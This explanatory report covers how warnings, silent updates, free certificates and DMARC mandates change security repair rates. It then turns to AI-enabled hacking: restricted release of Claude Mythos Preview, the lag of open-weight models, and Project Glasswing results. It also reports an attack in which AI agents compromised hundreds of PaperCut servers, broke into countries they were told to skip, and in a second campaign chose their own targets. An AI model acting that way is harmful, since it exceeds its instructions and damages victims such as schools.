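Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran two more trials on websites. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), they divided about 44,000 vulnerable sites into five equal groups, kept one as a control, and tested a different notification channel on each of the others. For *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), they wrote to the owners of more than 20,000 sites. Some ran an outdated version of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Others had accidentally published the folder in which Git, a tool for programmers, keeps a project's full history, sometimes including passwords. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial of notices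 about PDF files that criminals had planted on other people's websites as bait.

| What the notice was about | What counted as a fix | With a notice | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | Contact patched at least one machine | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Exposed Git folders, after six weeks | Site no longer exposed | about 24% | 13% |
| Outdated WordPress, after six weeks | Site no longer vulnerable | about 17% | 14% |
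| Clickbait PDFs | File gone | 29.6% | 6.1% |

In all four rows, notices raised the repair rate by 3 to 24 percentage points, but most of those warned had not acted when the researchers measured it.

### Why most warnings fail

Many warnings never reach anyone. In the 2016 website trial, Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports, and recipients opened or acknowledged only 2,064 (5.8%). About 40% of the owners who did read a report fixed the problem. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

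Spam filters were probably part of the reason. In the later trial, the researchers put an image in some emails that let them detect when the message was opened. Owners opened 10% of the emails sent to mailboxes run by Google, compared with 45% at Microsoft and 37% elsewhere. A difference in recipients' interest is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so Google's filter probably caught many of the warnings. The team also tried phone calls, letters and social media messages on owners who had not responded, but these did not look any more promising.

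Writing to the company that hosts a website doesn't solve the problem either. The five largest hosting providers in the 2016 trial, which hosted about a quarter of the vulnerable sites, did not react. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study based on interviews with such companies, found that they often regard flaws in a website as the customer's business and blame negligent owners. Official intermediaries did little better. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8% of the networks that got a detailed email directly had acted, compared with 3.1% of those the researchers tried to reach through national computer emergency teams and 1.4% of those they tried to reach through the American team.

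The effect of a warning also fades quickly. By the fifth day, networks warned about their firewalls were making repairs no faster than the control group, and a second email a month later had no effect. Website owners kept responding for somewhat longer. In the Git trial, the gap between warned and unwarned sites grew from 7 points to 11 after a reminder at two weeks, but another reminder two weeks later made no difference.

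Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, looked at a longer period. In March 2026 they used public records to assess 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations, and sent individual reports about 43 of the domains. When they checked again in November, 52% of the serious problems had gone from the domains they had reported on and 54% from the others.

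They concluded that private emails had no measurable effect, but their study could easily have missed one. They did not choose the recipients at random, and they could recheck only 44 serious findings in one group and 35 in the other. With so few findings, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points either way, so a benefit as large as that of the Heartbleed warnings could go undetected. The eight months before the recheck were also long enough for unwarned organisations to catch up through routine maintenance. If a warning had brought a repair forward from July to March, it would have cut exposure by four months, but the November recheck would not have shown the difference.

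Internet providers can go further and cut off an infected or vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. *Am I Infected?* (2025) cites a study of infected household devices in which quarantine led to a high rate of repair, while emails alone had no observable effect. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, extended quarantine to machines that were vulnerable but not yet infected. They reasoned that ordinary notices fail both to reach the right person and to give that person a reason to act. Losing the internet connection does both. It also shifts some of the burden from strangers to the owner, much as Varian proposed. The method is unsuitable for some machines, such as a hospital's scanner.

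### Updates that need no decision

A software company can install a fix itself instead of warning users. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four web browsers that handled updates differently. Browsers report their version when they request a page, so the researchers used Google's server logs to count how many of each browser's daily users had the newest version. The table gives the best result for each browser 21 days after a release.

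| Browser | How an update reached the user in 2009 | Users on the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checked every five hours and installed in the background, with no way to switch this off | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, then asked the user to approve and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Arrived through Apple's general software updates, usually for the user to approve | 53% |
| Opera | Notified the user, who had to reinstall the browser and make about ten choices | 24% |

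Each extra step reduced the number of people who updated. But Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days because its prompt pushed people to restart, while Chrome gave no prompt and its update took effect only when they happened to close the browser. Duebendorfer and Frei suggested adding a gentle reminder to Chrome to combine the strengths of both designs.

The browsers also had different users. Chrome was less than a year old, and people who try a new browser in its first months may be unusually keen on new software. One of the researchers also worked for Google, which makes Chrome. Safari is a better comparison because its rules changed while its users stayed roughly the same. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks. Version 3.2.1, released seven months later, required a recent version of Apple's operating system with its updates installed, and it reached only 33%.

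These figures describe people who were actively browsing. The later study of Symantec's data counted every installed copy and also ranked Chrome well ahead of the other programs, so silent updates had an advantage under both ways of counting.

The emails in the 2017 trial did little for WordPress sites, which may be because WordPress had introduced automatic updates in late 2013. Only about a third of WordPress owners who read the report acted on it, compared with about three quarters of Git owners. Sites that updated automatically had already fixed the flaw, so the emails went mainly to neglected sites. Among the owners who read the report, those who fixed the flaw had last changed their site's content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for those who did nothing. A good default can therefore make later warnings look useless, because the sites whose owners would have responded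 are already fixed.

Silent updates take control away from users. After an earlier study of browsers, people wrote to Duebendorfer and Frei to explain why they refused updates. Some had seen an update interrupt a public presentation, and others had lost an interface they liked or had a system break. A browser company can usually repair such damage with another update the next day. This is harder when an update stops the whole computer from starting, as a CrowdStrike update did.

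### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web browsing, shows what can happen when a defence becomes free. In 2014, 45% of the million most popular websites supported it. A site needed a certificate, which usually cost money, and somebody had to install it and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gives certificates away and lets a program on the server install and renew them. Encrypted traffic then grew to make up most web traffic.

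The effect of free certificates on the spread of website encryption is hard to separate from the effect of browser and search changes over the same period. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014. From January 2017 Chrome marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and from July 2018 it marked all unencrypted pages that way. These changes applied to practically every website, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The closest thing to a test is the year after Let's Encrypt opened, when certificates were free and the warnings had not started. Even then, some owners may have acted early, because Google announced the warnings in September 2016.

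In terms of Ozment and Schechter's model, Let's Encrypt lowered the cost of adopting encryption while the warnings raised the benefit, and either could have taken websites past the tipping point. Someone running a small recipe blog gains little from encryption, even if it is free, but does care if visitors see the words "Not secure". A small charity might care about the warning but be unable to pay for a certificate. The two changes probably reinforced each other, and if so, there is no single answer to how much of the growth each caused.

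The effect of automation is easier to see. After Heartbleed, site owners needed to replace their certificates as well as patch their software, because attackers might have copied the secret keys. Only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates, and 14% of those reused the old key, which defeated the purpose. In Vallet and Monnier's data, certificates about to expire were the only kind of problem that reliably went away. All seven cases they rechecked were resolved by November, compared with 35 of the other 72 serious findings. Seven is a small sample, but Vallet and Monnier point out that automatic renewal fixes this problem without anyone having to act.

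### An order with a deadline

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to protect their email and websites. The order, published by the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, as *BOD 18-01*, gave them one year to set a DMARC policy of "reject" on their main domains and on any machine that sent mail. They also had to send the automatic reports about failing messages to a central government office. This let the office see which agencies were lagging, a check that England's health service lacked before WannaCry.

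Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives figures from Agari, an email security company that tracked the result. When the order came out, about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC policy and fewer than 10% were at "reject". A year later, 85% had a policy and at least 74% were at "reject". Much of the increase came early. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* reports that Agari found adoption at 34% in November 2017 and 47% in December. *The Coverage Gap*, which starts from a slightly lower baseline, reports that adoption eventually passed 99%.

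There was no control group, because the order applied to every agency it could reach. But a general trend is unlikely to explain the increase, since studies of popular domains from before 2019 mostly found adoption below 5%. It is harder to tell which part of the order caused the increase. The order combined a deadline, a specific setting and central monitoring, and it came from an authority that agencies could not easily ignore. Few private companies answer to such an authority. Agari also sold the products that agencies needed to comply, which gave it a reason to exaggerate, but doing so would have been risky because anyone can check a DMARC policy.

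The government asked less of other organisations. CISA's guide for them, *Enhance Email & Web Security*, suggests starting with a policy of "none" and at least one address for reports.

### Rules that accept a policy of "none"

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone who sent large volumes of mail to their users would need a DMARC policy. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 February 2024 for Gmail and February 2024 for Yahoo. Länge and colleagues agree about Yahoo but put Google's rule in June, perhaps because Google introduced its requirements in stages. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025. Google and Microsoft apply the rule to senders of more than 5,000 messages a day. All three companies may reject mail from senders who don't comply or put it in the spam folder.

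Because of this penalty, a firm that publishes a DMARC policy now also protects the delivery of its own newsletters and invoices. But the rules accept a policy of "none", which blocks nothing, so a firm can get this benefit without blocking any mail. Microsoft recommends "reject", while Google and Yahoo describe "none" as enough to begin with.

The table compares the bulk-sender rules with the federal order. Their later figures come from a scan of 1.8 million domains by EasyDMARC (2026), another company that sells DMARC tools. The earlier figure for the bulk-sender rules, 22.6%, comes from an academic scan of the top million domains in May 2023.

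| | Federal order | Bulk-sender rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest policy that complies | Reject | None |
| Domains with a policy before | about 18% | 22.6% |
| Domains with a policy after | 85%, after one year | 52.1%, in early 2026 |
| Domains that ask for blocking after | at least 74% | 22.9% |
| Share of policies that ask for blocking | at least 87% | 44% |

Both rules greatly increased the number of published policies. Domain owners mostly did only what the rules required, so the bulk-sender rules left a much larger enforcement gap than the other rule did. EasyDMARC attributes the growth from 2023 to 2025 to compliance. It found that only about 9% of domains both asked for blocking and collected reports.

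The comparison has weaknesses. The two scans used different lists of domains, and Microsoft's rule arrived partway through the period. Many of the domains that adopted a policy can't send 5,000 messages a day. Their owners may have followed general advice from mailing services or adopted DMARC for some other reason.

A rule that accepts "none" could still lead to blocking later, if domain owners treat "none" as a trial period. EasyDMARC sees signs of this in 2026. Among the 500 largest American companies, 95% now have a policy and more than 80% enforce it, up from 62.7% in its figures for the previous year. No mailbox provider required them to enforce it, but these companies have brands to protect and staff to do the work. Länge and colleagues found that owners of popular domains in general seldom switch quickly from "none" to blocking. The federal order also allowed a trial period, but with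 an end date.

The rules look more effective when measured by messages instead of domains. TechnologyChecker reports that only 5.3% of the messages that the internet company Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2026 came from domains without a DMARC policy, down from 6.5% a year earlier. Large senders produce most mail, and nearly all of them now comply.

### Whether any of these defences beat the attackers

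The changes that increased actual coverage either left owners little to decide, as with Chrome's silent updates, or imposed consequences for doing nothing, as with quarantine and the federal order. Warnings helped a minority of owners to act sooner. The bulk-sender rules produced mostly formal compliance, although they also gave owners the reports they would need to start blocking forged email. HTTPS coverage certainly grew, and free certificates and browser warnings both contributed.

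A faster defence can still arrive after the attack. In traffic recorded on four networks, the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed came 21 and a half hours after the flaw became public. Most of the best-known websites patched within 24 hours, about as quickly as the first attackers moved, but the warning emails went out three weeks later. Stock and colleagues recall that in 2014 attackers exploited a flaw in Drupal, another program for building websites, to plant backdoors in thousands of servers within seven hours of its disclosure. No letter or legal order can work that fast, but a program that checks for updates every five hours might, if it also restarts itself.

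Chrome's silent updates reached 97% of active users in three weeks, about as long as attackers typically took, judging by the 19-day median in the study of Symantec's data. By that measure, Safari and Opera users were well behind the attackers.

Email defences started far behind, since criminals had been forging sender addresses for many years before the federal order, but the order closed most of the gap for federal domains within about a year. The bulk-sender rules have not made forgery rarer overall. Cloudflare classed 15.4% of the mail it scanned in the third quarter of 2026 as attempted spoofing, up from 12.8% a year earlier, and the share it judged malicious doubled to 10.7%. These are attempts that a filter caught, and Cloudflare often revises its recent figures, so they don't show that more forgeries reached anyone, but they do suggest that attackers have found other routes. DMARC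 does nothing against criminals who register their own domains, and in an early count for July 2026, 43% of the messages Cloudflare flagged carried a warning sign that the domain was newly registered, compared with 26% a year before.

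## AI-enabled hacking and the head start for defenders

Criminals usually get a new attack tool before defenders have seen it. With AI, the company that trains a model often learns what it can do months before criminals have anything as good, and it could use those months to help defenders prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, by giving it only to selected organisations. The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders can repair before it ends.

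### Why restriction only buys time

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period, from the first demonstration of a capability to its wide availability, an adaptation buffer. Toner argues that the best models cost more to build each year, but a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper to reach. The first model to reach it may be very expensive, but the cost then falls quickly, as Pilz, Heim and Brown found with image classifiers.

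Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner expects controls on AI to become similarly invasive and ineffective, and wants governments to use the delay to improve defences. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, get new AI capabilities into widely used security software before attackers have them, and plan for recovery from a large attack.

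*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, instead proposes keeping dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands, as governments try to do with nuclear material. States would track the location of advanced AI chips. Companies would guard their models' parameters against theft, and detect and refuse malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens. This approach is most attractive where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, because stopping most attacks is then not enough.

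Toner accepts that such attackers exist and that society isn't ready for them, but doubts that the controls could hold. Chip tracking may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it can't stop somebody running a copied model on eight chips in a basement. Toner also admits that adaptation could fail, for instance if several new threats arrived at once, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

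The two positions differ less in practice than in principle. Toner favours keeping new models private for a while, and reports that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Guarding a model's parameters also helps both strategies, because a theft ends the delay early. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

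Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events that leads to harm. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Non-proliferation acts on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the rest of the chain in three ways:

- Avoidance makes misuse harder or more costly, for example through agreements that let countries prosecute each other's hackers.
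- Defence stops misuse from succeeding, for example by blocking a fraudulent email.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through spare equipment and rapid repair plans at a power company.

Most of the argument about speed concerns defence, but remedy matters more when defence is slow. A power company that can restore its systems in a day is better off even if an attack arrives before the patch.

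### How long the buffer lasts

Defenders' head start ends, roughly, when an open-weight model reaches the same level of hacking ability, since anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. It used 70 short hacking tasks and some simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the long attack.

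The research group Epoch AI has made similar estimates with its own indexes of many tests, which it summarises in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Ability | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, for models released by June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |

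AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 shows less sign of narrowing, though the two groups use different tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the general gap by almost half. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

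The size of the gap also depends on the task. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of writing exploits. Z.ai initially limited the model to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

In June, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. But a buffer of half a year still helps anyone who can act within it. Anthropic launched its programme on 7 April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, one as good as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and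 early November. AISI cautions that the past gap may not predict this one, because Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps it had measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made another in the same month, so no single company controlled how long the buffer would last.

When an open model catches up, it tends to be cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The simulated networks were undefended, so the scores overstate what these models could do against an alert company. Safeguards hardly slowed the open models. In a separate test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

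### From a published fix to a working attack

Defenders also face a much shorter race over each flaw, to install the patch before attackers use it to build an exploit. Building one this way used to take rare expertise, which gave defenders time to install the patch. Anthropic's security researchers tested how much of that time remains by giving Mythos Preview patches for flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it could not have read about them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports the results.

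Mythos Preview made eight working exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, and another eight from 18 Firefox patches. It failed on more than half of the patches, but an attacker needs only one working exploit. Anthropic says its public models can also do this when their safeguards are off, though less often.

By October an open-weight model could do some of the same work. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users could get the update. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the source code before the new version ships. Automatic updates gave browsers a great advantage in earlier studies, but they can't deliver a fix until the new version is released.

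Software developers have usually kept the details of a flaw secret for about 45 days after releasing a patch, to give users time to update. If a model can work out the flaw from the patch in an afternoon, that secrecy protects few people. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks open-source projects need to shorten the time from fix to release.

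Attacks on real systems also come soon after a flaw is disclosed. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, another programming tool, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These times are alarming, but attackers moved about as fast on the Heartbleed and Drupal flaws in 2014.

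The fastest attackers have therefore been this fast for more than a decade. AI probably changes how quickly exploits appear in ordinary cases. They typically took weeks in the older Windows data, but at $1,000 an exploit, many more flaws become worth attacking in the first week. A few quick cases aren't enough to tell how far the typical time has fallen.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it published a security advisory about versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a network of decoy sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

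| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the software |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network confirmed |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems compromised |
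| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, with at least 440 systems compromised in all |

The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed hundreds of AI agents running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' parameters. GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. Schools and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the 440 systems, a share that GreyNoise attributes mostly to who buys PaperCut.

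The patched version was available before the attacker started work, since the attacker downloaded both the patched and vulnerable versions. But 27 August was a Thursday, and the following Monday was a public holiday in England. An English school that missed the advisory on Thursday had one working day, Friday, to act on it before the agents began their main campaign on Tuesday morning, and many schools were still closed for the summer.

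AI explains only part of this speed. Four days passed before the attacker did anything, and a skilled human might have built the exploit in the same week. Large-scale attacks are not new either, as the Code Red worm showed in 2001. Still, the attacker went from an empty workspace to a real victim in a strikingly short four hours. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another 2026 campaign run on a DeepSeek model, in which the operator sent the agent one instruction and the agent then chose its own targets.

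The campaign illustrates the framework of Bernardi and colleagues. Restricting American models did not stop the attacker, who used a model that anyone could download. Avoidance may have played a small part. The attacker told the agents to skip 28 countries, starting with Russia and China, perhaps out of fear of the police there. But the list also included Namibia and Zimbabwe, and the agents broke into systems in some of the listed countries anyway.

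Ordinary defences limited the damage. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of a network at only 12 organisations, in some cases through flaws dating from 2021, and a Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attempt. Victims also had time to respond, because the attacker often waited days before returning to a compromised system. GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident response companies to warn them.

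### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. The first 50 or so partners, which build or maintain widely used software, used Mythos Preview to search their own code, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic later described a purpose close to Toner's idea, saying the programme gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached criminals.

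Some partners used that window well. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Together, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products without announcing each flaw.

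The open-source work is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard. These are its totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

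Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside review. Still, maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received. The count doesn't show how many users have installed those patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this record a "staggering failure", counting only 217 fixes against nearly 38,000 findings, and 15 new fixes since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why the number of fixes can be given as 217 or 629. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, but maintainers have released patches for 629, whether or not they replied. Dividing by 38,000 is also unfair, since most of those findings are unreviewed guesses that no maintainer has seen. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic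 sells the models, so each has a reason to choose the number that suits it.

VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on quality. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws, and confirmed six as minor flaws. The other nine were awaiting a decision. KIberblick also cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

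Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate and curl's rejections can both be accurate, because an outside firm can confirm that a bug exists while the maintainer sees no danger in it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the May figures odd and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before users have the patch would endanger them. That is reasonable for any one flaw, but it means outsiders can judge the programme properly only after most of the defenders' head start has passed.

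So far the flaws have done little harm. VulnCheck knows of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers have exploited. This could mean that the flaws were less dangerous than they were rated, that the patches came in time, or that criminals had easier targets.

### Who was left out

Project Glasswing's first partners included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, from more than 15 countries, to cover these industries better. They joined two months into a head start that might last seven months. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need access to such tools.

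In August the company began reaching more of them without handing out the model. Business customers can have its successor, Mythos 5, scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Security companies can build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers never type requests to the model, so it is much harder to use it for attacks. This approach also avoids much of the delay of buying and approving something new.

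The invented example below shows why the same head start can be more than enough for one defender and useless for another. It compares a browser maker with automatic updates, a software library run by volunteers, and a water utility that installs updates once a year. Months run from the start of a seven-month buffer. The fourth column is for a ten-month buffer, the fifth for installation in half the time, and the last for both changes together.

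| Defender | Fix ready / installed on most machines | Seven-month buffer | Ten-month buffer | Installation twice as fast | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | Month 1 / month 2 | 5 months early | 8 months early | 5.5 months early | 8.5 months early |
| Volunteer library | Month 6 / month 12 | 5 months late | 2 months late | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| Water utility | Month 5 / month 15 | 8 months late | 5 months late | 3 months late | On time |

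The browser maker would have been safe without any extension. The other two are safe only with both changes, which supports Toner's view that restriction is worth having only if defenders use the time. The example assumes that the danger starts all at once when the buffer ends, but in reality some attackers will find the flaw sooner and others will take a while to start using the new model.

### Repair by machine

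AI can speed up other defensive work besides the search for flaws. By June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to catch flaws in new code before release. Anthropic also suggests using such models to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors, so that those errors don't have to be patched one by one.

Companies that own their code can already repair it quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the number that open-source maintainers had patched by November. The customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that is weaker than the one Glasswing's partners had. Anthropic says this is because companies can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.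 The customers' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

With help, open-source projects could narrow that gap. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software. KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service that checks each finding and attaches proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. This checking limits how many reports the service can send but leaves less work for volunteer maintainers.

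Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible further stage in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the products they buy, without waiting for the vendor. A bank with a security team might manage this, but a school with one part-time technician would have to trust an AI-written change to software its staff don't understand.

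*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that many ordinary firms spend little on security. Attackers can use a better model on the day they get it, but these firms may never buy the matching defence, so AI might widen the gap between well-run organisations and the rest. The PaperCut victims fit this pattern only in part, because even a careful school could have missed a patch released just before a long weekend.

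### The slow step

Anthropic said in May that finding flaws no longer holds defenders back, and the gap between 37,966 possible flaws and 6,376 reviewed ones supports this. In open-source software, human judgement is the slow step, because someone has to decide whether a report is real and serious, then write or approve a change that doesn't break anything. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

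Users take even longer to install a patch. The earlier Windows study found that users took a median of 45 days to patch half of their vulnerable machines. Adding Anthropic's two weeks for writing the patch gives 59 days from the report of a vulnerability until half the machines are patched. If AI cut the writing to one day, the total would fall to 46 days. If automatic updates instead cut installation to the three weeks that Chrome needed to reach nearly all of its active users, the total would fall to 35 days, and far more than half of users would have the patch.

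Before a patch is released, an attacker has to find the flaw independently. Afterward, the patch itself reveals the flaw, and a model may need only hours to exploit it. Installing patches faster therefore shortens the dangerous period between release and installation, while writing them faster makes that period start sooner without shortening it.

More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects the number it releases to keep growing. If administrators can test and install only as many as before, finding more flaws could leave more machines exposed to known flaws, at least for a time.

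Access to Mythos would not have helped the victims of the PaperCut campaign. The flaw was known and a patch existed, but they needed somebody to install it over a weekend. The campaign hit only the versions that customers ran on their own servers. PaperCut also offers a cloud version, which a school does not have to patch itself.

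## Case reports: sexual image generators and cloned voices

The criminal behind the PaperCut campaign had to get an exploit working and then direct hundreds of AI agents. Making fake nudes or cloning voices with AI takes no such skill, because companies sell tools for both as consumer products. "Nudification" services turn a photo of a clothed person, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude. Voice cloning services imitate a particular person's speech from a short recording. Developers released these tools straight to the public, without an adaptation buffer like the one Anthropic tried to create for hacking.

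### From the first app to the first deadline

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace the problem to December 2017, when Reddit users were making fake nudes of celebrities by swapping faces. Two months later, Reddit banned their group, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a dedicated website that came to call itself the largest of its kind.

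Face-swapping took some technical knowledge. An app that appeared in 2019 required none and had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men, because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Later services used newer image models, and in September 2023 the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 of them.

| Date | Spread of the tools | Response |
|---|---|---|
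| December 2017 | Reddit users share fake nudes of celebrities | |
| February 2018 | Many users move to a dedicated site | Reddit bans the group |
| 2019 | An undressing app has over 95,000 users | |
| September 2023 | 34 services draw 24 million visitors | |
| May 2025 | | The largest distribution site closes, and the US Take It Down Act becomes law |
| December 2025 | The chatbot built into X makes thousands of sexualised images | X restricts it in January |
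| 19 May 2026 | | American platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| 2 December 2026 | | An EU ban on the services begins |

If the American removal rule is the first working defence, the arrival lag was about seven years, counting from the 2019 app. Some states acted much sooner. Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to faked ones in July 2019, but a law that punishes individuals works only when the police can find them.

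Good spam filters took about as long to develop, but engineers first had to find a method that worked. Requiring platforms to take down reported images did not require inventing anything, and journalists had described the problem by the end of 2017. Most of this delay therefore came from legislators and companies deciding whether to act.

### How many young people are affected

Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide. In a study of 11 countries with ECPAT and INTERPOL, UNICEF found that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. UNICEF's figure is presumably scaled up from a sample, but it is 2,000 times the number of students in the 2026 count, and a gap that large shows how few cases become public.

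Survey results also differ. The table compares UNICEF's figure with those from two American surveys, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Said they were victims | Said they had made such images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | 6% | 2%, of another person |
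| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | 36% | 55%, including images of themselves |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | 4% within a year in some countries | – |

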